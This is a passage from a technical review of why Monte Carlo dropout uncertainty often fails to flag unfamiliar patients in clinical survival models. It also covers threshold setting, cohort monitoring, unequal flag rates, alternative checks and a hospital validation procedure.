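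Liu and colleagues point out a related weakness in using spread to find errors. All the passes can agree closely on a patient's survival and still rank that patient incorrectly. Spread measures only how much the predictions vary around their average, so an error they all share does not affect it.

### Ignored features and overlapping groups

A network can discard the information that makes a patient unusual. Suppose the records include kidney function, but every patient in the training data had healthy kidneys. The small differences in their kidney function had no effect on cancer survival, so training reduced the weights on it almost to zero. A new patient on dialysis has a value far outside the training range, but that value barely changes the sampled curves, so the score stays low even though kidney failure could greatly affect survival.

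Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a basic limit of models trained for prediction. Such a model learns features that separate the outcomes in its training data, and nothing in the training pushes it to learn features that separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. When they showed dogs to an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, its internal representations of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, because training had never required it to distinguish them. A detector based on the distance between representations had an AUROC of only 0.537.

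They also tested how much information remained in the representations of larger networks. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups. For the largest network, trained on images from across the internet, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on the hardest set. More training data and larger networks reduced the problem slowly.

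A patient can also have ordinary values on every input but in an unusual combination. Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so patients who are high on one are usually high on the other. One new patient is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both. Another is 1.5 above on the first and 1.5 below on the second, a combination that almost never occurs.

In the linear dropout unit described earlier, the variance depends on the square of each input, so these two patients get the same spread. They also would if the unit's weights had independent Gaussian distributions. Exact Bayesian linear regression takes the correlation into account and, with plenty of training data, would give the second patient about 4.4 times the standard deviation of the first. A deeper network might respond to the combination, but only if it had learned features that depend on both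 measurements together.

Some groups may be hard to separate by any method because their records resemble those of familiar patients. Ulmer and colleagues plotted eICU patients in two dimensions and found the elective patients scattered among the others, even though many features had different averages. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the full record, but their autoencoder and density model also separated such groups poorly. A low score can be reasonable here, since the training data do contain patients with similar records.

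### Changes in outcome or censoring that leave the inputs unchanged

Suppose a new treatment halves the hazard of death at every age and stage, but the hospital's records do not include it. A patient whose chance of surviving five years was 50% now has a chance of √0.5, or about 71%. The old network still predicts 50%, with the same spread across samples as before.

If the mix of patients is also unchanged, any score computed from the inputs has a detection AUROC of 0.5, whether it comes from dropout, a deep ensemble, a distance-aware network or an autoencoder. If the treatment also attracted a different mix of patients, these scores might change, but they would reflect the mix rather than the treatment's effect.

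The change shows up only in patients' outcomes, which take time to observe. For 100 patients with a predicted five-year survival of 50% and a constant hazard, the old model predicts about 13 deaths in the first year. The new treatment reduces the expected number to about 7. In a group this small, a difference of 6 deaths is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Recording the treatment may not help if no training patient received it. With dropout and weight decay, the treatment input would add nothing to the spread, as in the earlier drug example. The spread could widen in a network that kept its prior uncertainty, but this would be because the input value is new, not because the outcome changed.

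Changes in censoring leave the old model's predictions as accurate as before, so there is no reason for its score to rise. They are instead a risk for models trained on the new records.

In the earlier example of ten patients, the estimated two-year survival was 67%, but the true figure would have been 50% if both patients who left had died in the second year. A million patients with the same pattern of departures would still give an estimate of 67%, with almost no sampling error. Networks trained on these records could all give nearly the same wrong estimate, because the records don't include what happened to the patients who left.

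### High scores for familiar patients

High scores among familiar patients also make a detector less useful, because unfamiliar patients then stand out less. A familiar patient can score high because of a rare characteristic whose effect is large and precisely estimated. Suppose a mutation occurs in 1% of 50,000 training patients and raises the log-risk by 1.5. If half of the 500 carriers died during follow-up, the standard error of the mutation's estimated effect would be about 0.06. A linear unit with a yes/no input for the mutation and a 20% drop rate would still give each carrier a spread of 0.75. This is three times the spread of the unfamiliar 35-year-old in the earlier example, even though the training data support the carrier's prediction well.

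*NOMU* (2021), a paper on model uncertainty in neural networks, reports a more extreme case in a regression problem. At every training point, the dropout spread was more than 100 times the standard deviation of the noise. Noise practically never moves an observation that far from the true value, so the data at those points justified much more confidence. *NOMU* attributes this to a poor approximation of the posterior rather than to an unreasonable prior.

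Prognosis can also raise the score. For the reasons given earlier, a familiar patient with a predicted survival near 40% can easily have a higher score than an unfamiliar one with a predicted survival of 99%. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with familiar photographs that had more than one correct label because they showed several objects. Their classifiers were more uncertain about these photographs than about others, and separating them from one difficult set of unfamiliar images gave an AUROC of only about 0.6.

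A high score can be useful if the hospital wants to identify difficult predictions, since a patient whose outcome is close to a coin toss may need more discussion with a doctor. But Liu and colleagues note that spread can also flag patients whom the model ranks correctly, as it would with most carriers of the mutation.

### Tuned dropout rates

Defenders of dropout can reasonably object that many experiments used an arbitrary drop rate. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) largely attributes to this choice the fact that dropout is less well calibrated than ensembles, and recommends searching for a good rate. Concrete Dropout instead learns the rates during training. In principle, a learned rate can fall as the training set grows, which would partly answer the objection that dropout ignores the amount of data.

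But a better rate mostly corrects the overall size of the spread, which does not change the order of patients or the AUROC. Recalibrating the scores after training also leaves the AUROC unchanged if it preserves their order.

Using a separate dropout rate for each layer can change the order of patients' scores, but each rate is still the same for every patient. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Concrete Dropout, which learns a rate per layer rather than a distribution for each weight. The placement of dropout may matter more. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* suggests limiting it to the inner layers when predictions vary widely, because dropout just before the output makes the spread grow with the size of the prediction.

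In some tests, detection stayed poor even after tuning. Ulmer and colleagues tried 40 configurations of their dropout network, including different dropout rates, and it still missed most of the removed groups. Djupskås and colleagues also tuned their settings before their experiments. Neither team appears to have tuned for detection itself, so a better setting might exist. Finding it would require examples of unfamiliar patients, and a dropout rate chosen for one unfamiliar group might not work for another.

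### Better architectures

In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) survey alternatives to dropout and regard deep ensembles as the standard to beat. They also rate several distance-aware networks among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These networks need only one pass, so they require much less computation than an ensemble. The survey concentrates on classification, and methods that work well on images may not work well on patient records.

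Distance-aware networks base their uncertainty on a patient's distance from the training data, which dropout does not track. Because they don't rely on disagreement between passes, they can also reduce the problem of all passes sharing one training run. But they usually measure distance in the network's internal representation, so if training has discarded information about kidney function, a patient on dialysis can still appear close to the training data.

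The survival versions remain largely untested for detecting unfamiliar patients. Lillelund and colleagues found that SNGP was well calibrated, and Monod and colleagues found the same for NeuralSurv. Good calibration makes both models plausible candidates, but it does not show that they would detect such patients.

Li and colleagues argue that even perfect epistemic uncertainty is the wrong measure for detecting unfamiliar cases. With unlimited training data, a model can become certain of its weights, and its epistemic uncertainty then disappears even for unfamiliar cases. When they fitted a Bayesian last layer to image features, detection got worse as they added training data.

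This argument is strong for models with a fixed, limited form. A linear model trained on enough patients over 60 would have almost no uncertainty in its slope for age, and so almost none in its prediction for a 35-year-old, even if the straight line were wrong at that age. The experiment is weaker evidence because it scored images by the highest class probability, which also includes chance variation. In the earlier example of exact Bayesian regression, adding training patients shrinks the log-risk spread for both the 35-year-old and the 70-year-old, but the 35-year-old's spread is always twice as large.

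### The argument that harmless shifts need no warning

Work on images supports Avati and colleagues' objection that accurate predictions need no warning. Li and colleagues point out that many applications need models that work across hospitals and types of equipment, rather than flag every difference. Designers make image networks insensitive to changes that should not affect the answer. Using the same network's predictions to detect those changes works against this design.

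They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a chosen set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of the tests with new kinds of objects but lowered accuracy on shifted versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A hospital could therefore make useful predictions worse by training its model to treat every unfamiliar patient as uncertain.

This defence does not cover the missed emergency admissions or the longer scan exposures, where predictions became clearly worse. To rely on this defence, a hospital would need evidence that the score rises when predictions get worse, even if it stays low for harmless changes.

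A shift can be harmful even if the C-index is stable. If a new treatment halves everyone's hazard, patients remain in the same order of risk, and the C-index can stay almost unchanged, but a predicted survival of 50% is then 21 percentage points too low. That error may matter little if a doctor uses the model only to decide whom to see first, but it could lead to the wrong choice if the doctor uses the probability to decide on chemotherapy.

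### Diagnostic tests for each failure

Several of these failures can occur together, and a low detection AUROC alone is not enough to identify which are present. The tests below can help separate them.

| Failure mode | Sign | Diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Low spread in survival but wide spread in log-risk | Move one input outward in steps and plot both spreads |
| Dropout noise ignores the amount of data | Similar log-risk spread in well-covered and empty regions | Retrain on larger samples, then remove an age band and check whether the spread rises there |
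| Shared training run | Dropout passes agree, but retrained networks do not | Compare the spread within each network with the differences between networks |
| Ignored features | Large changes in an input barely affect the curves | Train a classifier to separate the groups from the raw records, then from the network's last hidden layer; only the first succeeds |
| Overlapping groups | Familiar patients have records similar to those of the new group | Run the same two classifiers; neither separates the groups well |
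| Changed relation to outcome | Inputs and scores look normal, but the number of deaths does not | Compare predicted and observed survival in recent patients |
| Changed censoring | Patients leave follow-up earlier or for different reasons | Compare the timing and reasons for censoring, and trace a sample of those who left |
| High scores for familiar patients | Many high scorers have mid-range survival or a rare characteristic with a known effect | Check prediction accuracy among high-scoring patients from the training population |

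## Setting a flag threshold and adding other checks

A score of 0.08 is hard to interpret without knowing what familiar patients usually score. A hospital can find out by scoring patients from the training population whose records it kept out of training. It can then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores and refer later patients who score above it to a clinician. About 5% of familiar patients will then be flagged by mistake, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Using scores from the training patients could make the threshold too low, because training favors a small spread for those patients.

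The false-alarm rate is approximate. With 400 held-out patients, the true rate will usually lie between 3% and 7%, and with 100 it could be from 2% to 10%. The random passes also add noise, so a patient near the threshold may be above it in one run and below it in the next. Using the same dropout masks for every patient makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

If a hospital tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the best results, that threshold can look better than it is, because a confidence interval calculated separately at each threshold doesn't account for the search. Sesia and Svetnik (2025) warn against choosing a threshold this way in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, which covers the related task of selecting low-risk patients.

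A yes/no flag may also be more useful than the uncertainty score behind it. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), an AI agent for clinical decision support received dropout uncertainty scores from a chest X-ray classifier. The raw scores did not help the agent, but a yes/no warning of likely error cut its confident misdiagnoses on unreliable findings from 8.5% to 2.7%. Doctors might respond differently, and the warning was designed to flag likely errors rather than unfamiliar patients.

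Another option is to express uncertainty as a number of similar patients, called the effective sample size. The news summary *effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk* describes work by Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) on predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack. Five types of model had broadly similar overall accuracy, but the random forest's predictions had a median effective sample size of only four patients. A simple conversion is S(1 − S)/u², where u is the standard deviation of the predicted survival S. A prediction of 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points therefore has an effective sample size of four. With dropout this number would be misleading, because a higher drop rate would lower it even if the training data stayed the same.

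### A threshold on Mexican COVID-19 records

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) applied MC dropout to a neural classifier, not a survival model, that the researchers updated on quarterly batches of Mexican COVID-19 records. For each training window, they calculated the distribution of dropout uncertainties and treated patients above its 95th percentile as potentially out-of-distribution.

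The abstract reports the direction of the results but no figures. Macro-F1, which measures classification accuracy with equal weight for each class, was consistently higher for patients below the threshold. For these patients, it also hardly changed as the test period moved further from the training period. The flagged patients accounted for most of the errors.

A threshold that flags 5% of patients can catch more than half of all errors only if the classifier is wrong about fewer than 10% of patients. With an error rate of 20%, the threshold would have to flag more than 10%. So either the classifier was very accurate or flags became more common in later quarters, which would mean more work for clinicians.

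The study is evidence that dropout can find errors, but many of those errors may concern familiar patients with predictions near 50%.

Such records also vary by type of health institution, not only over time. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for describing dataset shifts, compared institution types in Mexican COVID-19 data from 2020 to 2024. Two types differed strongly from the rest, and one of them supplied very few patients. A threshold calculated from pooled records would mostly reflect the types with the most patients.

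### How many flags are right

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients are unfamiliar, and that the threshold flags 5% of the other 950. If the scores in both groups have normal distributions with the same variance, the detection AUROC determines the share of unfamiliar patients that the threshold flags. The two means differ by d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations, and the share flagged is 1 − Φ(1.645 − d).

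| Detection AUROC | Unfamiliar patients caught | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 2% | 48 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 48 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 48 | 9% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 48 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 48 | 44% |

At an AUROC of 0.60, clinicians review about 52 patients to find five unfamiliar ones, and they miss another 45 unfamiliar patients. If a review takes 15 minutes, finding each unfamiliar patient takes more than two and a half hours. At an AUROC of 0.85, it takes about 50 minutes. Flags are even less reliable when unfamiliar patients are rarer. If 1% of patients are unfamiliar, only 8% of flagged patients are unfamiliar, even at an AUROC of 0.85.

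This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal variance. If the unfamiliar patients' scores have twice the standard deviation of the familiar patients' scores, more of them lie above the threshold, and an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to catching 29% of unfamiliar patients instead of 10%. Studies should therefore report the share of unfamiliar patients caught at the chosen threshold as well as the AUROC.

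### Monitoring a whole cohort

A hospital can also test whether a group of recent patients has a higher average score than the held-out familiar ones. This is a much easier task. At an AUROC of 0.60, the two means differ by 0.358 standard deviations, and the average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations. With a large reference sample, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

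n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.358)² ≈ 48.2.

So 49 patients from the shifted group are enough to show that a new clinic is referring a different kind of patient, even if the score flags only one unfamiliar patient in ten. The hospital could count flags instead, as the lymphoma study's rejection rates for Toulouse and Dijon suggest, but it would then need about 155 patients because counting flags discards most of the information in the scores.

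The test needs only 49 patients when every patient in the cohort belongs to the shifted group. If only 5% do, the average moves by a twentieth as much and the test needs about 19,000 patients. Cohort monitoring is therefore suited to detecting shifts caused by a new scanner or referral route, but is of little use for detecting the occasional unusual patient.

The one-sided test fails when unfamiliar patients tend to score lower than familiar ones. At an AUROC of 0.40, the shifted group has a lower average, so the test almost never detects the shift, and adding patients makes detection even less likely. A two-sided test detects a change in either direction with 62 patients. No equally good fix exists for flagging individual patients. At the same AUROC, flagging the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores would catch only 6.5% of unfamiliar patients. Even a two-sided test of the average can miss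 a cohort in which some unfamiliar patients score high and others low.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, avoided this problem by comparing whole distributions. They studied 143,049 patients on general medicine wards in seven Toronto hospitals, using a network that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Their test compared the network's outputs for new and reference patients, without using sampled predictions or known outcomes. It detected shifts in patients admitted from nursing homes and in patients under 65, with larger shifts at younger ages. It detected no shift between the sexes.

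The test detected no shift over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with a rolling 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. Updating the network when the test detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

Such an alarm does not identify its cause, which may simply be that the new patients are sicker. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

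### Unequal flag rates by age and stage

A threshold that flags 5% of familiar patients overall can flag some groups much more often than others. Suppose 30% of familiar patients have higher-stage disease, and their scores average half a standard deviation above those of lower-stage patients only because their predicted survival is nearer the middle of the range. The threshold then flags 9.0% of higher-stage patients and 3.3% of lower-stage patients.

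Higher-stage patients would face more of the delays, repeat tests and worry that a review can bring. Lower-stage patients would get less scrutiny, even when the network has wrongly predicted an excellent outcome. Staff may start to dismiss flags if they find that most concern ordinary higher-stage patients.

Using a separate threshold for each stage would equalize the false-alarm rates, provided each stage has enough held-out patients. But equal rates are not always desirable. If the training data included few patients over 85, frequent flags in that group may be justified, and a separate threshold for that group would remove them.

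A density model used in place of dropout can still be unfair. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that when one outcome is rare in the training data, such a model can wrongly flag patients with that outcome as unfamiliar. Modelling each outcome separately doesn't solve this, because the hospital would have to know a patient's outcome to choose the right model.

### Checks that do not use sampled predictions

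The checks below cover different failures. SurvUnc and HazardDev also need no random passes, but they learn from ranking errors and predicted risk rather than distance from the training data.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range and missingness rules | Impossible values, ages outside the training range, extreme values that the network ignores | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
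| Density model or autoencoder | Unusual combinations, records from another source | Small changes in a few of many inputs |
| Distance to similar training patients | Sparse regions, including gaps between groups | Differences in inputs that the distance gives little weight |
| Evidential model | Patients whose representation is unlike the learned examples | Features lost before the representation |
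| Conformal survival bands | Overconfident predictions, on average | Individual unfamiliar patients, later changes in the population |
| Observed against predicted deaths | New treatments and other changes in outcome | Recent changes, until enough outcomes are known |

**Range and missingness rules.** Checking age against the training range flags the 35-year-old's record. Rules also work on inputs the network ignores, such as kidney function in the earlier example of the dialysis patient. But the limits have to be wide. With 18 independent inputs, rules that each flag 1% of familiar patients would together flag 17%, while rules that each flag 0.1% would together flag just under 2%.

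Missing values need their own rule, because software often fills them in before the network receives the record. At one of the Toronto hospitals, changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests caused detectable shifts. The network's AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. A switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift.

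**Density models and autoencoders.** Even a simple density model can catch the unusual combination described earlier, in which two measurements have a correlation of 0.9. If the training data follow a normal distribution, about 31% of familiar patients are at least as unusual as a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measurements. Fewer than one in a billion are at least as unusual as a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other. In the intensive care tests, though, autoencoders were far better at separating data sources than age groups.

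**Similarity to training patients.** Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed a similarity score in *A personalized Uncertainty Quantification framework for patient survival models*, using records of 1,383 patients who had radiosurgery for cancer that had spread to the brain. For each new patient, they sort the training patients by similarity, using a clinical risk score and the number of features that differ. They divide the list into ten groups and test whether the more similar groups also have more similar predictions. The score is a C-index, which equals 1 when ranking the groups by patient similarity and by prediction similarity gives the same order.

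Keeping only patients with high agreement raised the three models' AUROC by an average of 2% for predicting progression in the brain and 17% for predicting a combined outcome of progression or death. These gains are probably optimistic because they were measured at the best threshold in each case. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one dataset and that their measure of similarity includes a risk score specific to brain progression.

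The method has a more basic weakness for finding unfamiliar patients, because it ranks the training patients by similarity but ignores their distance from the new patient. The patients most similar to the 35-year-old might be in their early 60s, and the least similar in their 80s. If the network extrapolates smoothly with age, its prediction for the 35-year-old will also be closest to those for the early 60s and furthest from those for the 80s. Because the two orders agree, the method gives this patient the highest possible certainty. Measuring the distance to the tenth most similar training patient would avoid the problem, though the hospital would still have to decide how much each input should count.

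**Evidential models.** *DPsurv* describes a model that compares each tissue type on a microscope slide with prototypes, which are typical patterns learned from the training slides. Prototypes that resemble the tissue less provide less evidence. The model gives a lower and an upper survival curve. For a single tissue type, the gap between them at the predicted median survival time is 1/√(1 + hσ²), where h is the total weight of the evidence and σ² is the variance of the logarithm of survival time. With σ = 1, a weight of 4 gives bounds on the survival probability of 28% and 72%, and a weight of 0.4 gives 8% and 92%. With no evidence, the bounds would be 0% and 100%.

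The weight may not fall that far. Each prototype's similarity is exp(−γ²D), where the distance D cannot exceed 1 and training determines γ. If γ is 1, a prototype keeps at least 37% of its weight even for the strangest tissue, but if γ is 3, it can lose almost all of it. A detection test would show whether the learned values are large enough, but the experiments in *DPsurv* measured only accuracy and calibration.

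**Conformal survival bands.** Conformal methods use a separate set of calibration patients to check how often a model's predictions are wrong. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring*, use them to put bands around predicted survival curves. To test whether a new patient will live beyond three years, they count the calibration patients who died within three years and whose predicted survival probability at their time of death was at least as high as the new patient's at three years. If 19 of 999 calibration patients meet both conditions, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. A second model estimates the chance of censoring and supplies weights to correct for it.

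If a hospital selects patients whose whole band lies above 80% at three years, on average at least 80% of them should survive that long. This guarantee is approximate and depends on accurate censoring weights. It does not require the survival model to be correct or to come from the same population, so a hospital can apply the method to a model trained elsewhere.

The guarantee requires new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that the order in which they appear carries no information. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. If younger patients start to arrive after calibration, the guarantee no longer holds. The false-alarm rate of the 95th-percentile threshold depends on the same assumption, but the hospital uses that threshold to try to detect violations of it.

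The guarantee also covers the selected patients as a group, not each patient. If 90 of 100 selected patients have an 85% chance of surviving three years and the other 10, who are unfamiliar to the model, have a 40% chance, the average is 80.5%. The bands have met their target, but the predictions for those 10 patients are badly wrong.

Adding checks increases the number of false alarms. Three independent checks that each flag 5% of familiar patients would together flag 14%. To keep the total near 5%, each check could flag only about 1.7%, and at that rate a dropout score with an AUROC of 0.60 catches only 4% of unfamiliar patients. A hospital may do better to use such a score only for cohort monitoring and let stronger checks use the full 5% to flag individual patients.

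### A validation procedure

A hospital can test a flag on its own past records before using it on new patients.

1. **Leave out groups in both directions.** Train on older patients and test on younger ones, then reverse the split. Do the same for low and high stage and for each pair of sites. Subasri and colleagues' models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way, so one direction is not enough. Leave out a middle age band as well.

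2. **Set the threshold on familiar patients only.** Fix it before scoring the left-out group, and then report how many patients in each group it flags.

3. **Report the detection AUROC with an interval.** Near 0.5, about 260 patients in each group give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.05. This covers chance in the selection of patients but not in training, so the hospital should also retrain the network from several random starts and report every result.

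4. **Compare patients with similar predicted survival.** If the AUROC falls to 0.5 within these groups, the score was probably tracking prognosis.

5. **Check that the score rises with distance.** A patient of 59 should usually score lower than one of 35 if the training data begin at 60. Zadorozhny and colleagues made a similar check in intensive care, where they trained detectors on patients on their last day. Most of the detectors gave higher AUROCs for patients further from discharge, and the best was nearly perfect for those four to five days away.

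6. **Compare the score with simple rules.** These should include range limits, distance from the average age, and predicted risk itself. An age limit will always win when age defines the left-out group, so the comparison by site or stage is more informative. Dropout is worth its extra computation only if it catches patients whom the rules miss.

7. **Measure accuracy among flagged patients.** The comparison with unflagged patients should cover calibration as well as ranking, and should include censored patients.

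Flagged groups are small, and censoring can distort their death rates. Sesia and Svetnik's work on selecting low-risk patients uses a standard correction for censoring, which divides each recorded death by the estimated probability that the patient would still have been under follow-up at that time. Suppose ten of 50 flagged patients have a recorded death within five years, six when this probability was 90% and four when it was 50%. The corrected count is 6/0.9 + 4/0.5, or about 14.7, which gives a death rate of 29% instead of 20%. If the network predicted 15% for these patients, its predictions were probably too optimistic. But the standard error would be at least 6 percentage points, so a hospital that flags 50 patients a year may need several years of records to measure well how far off the predictions are.
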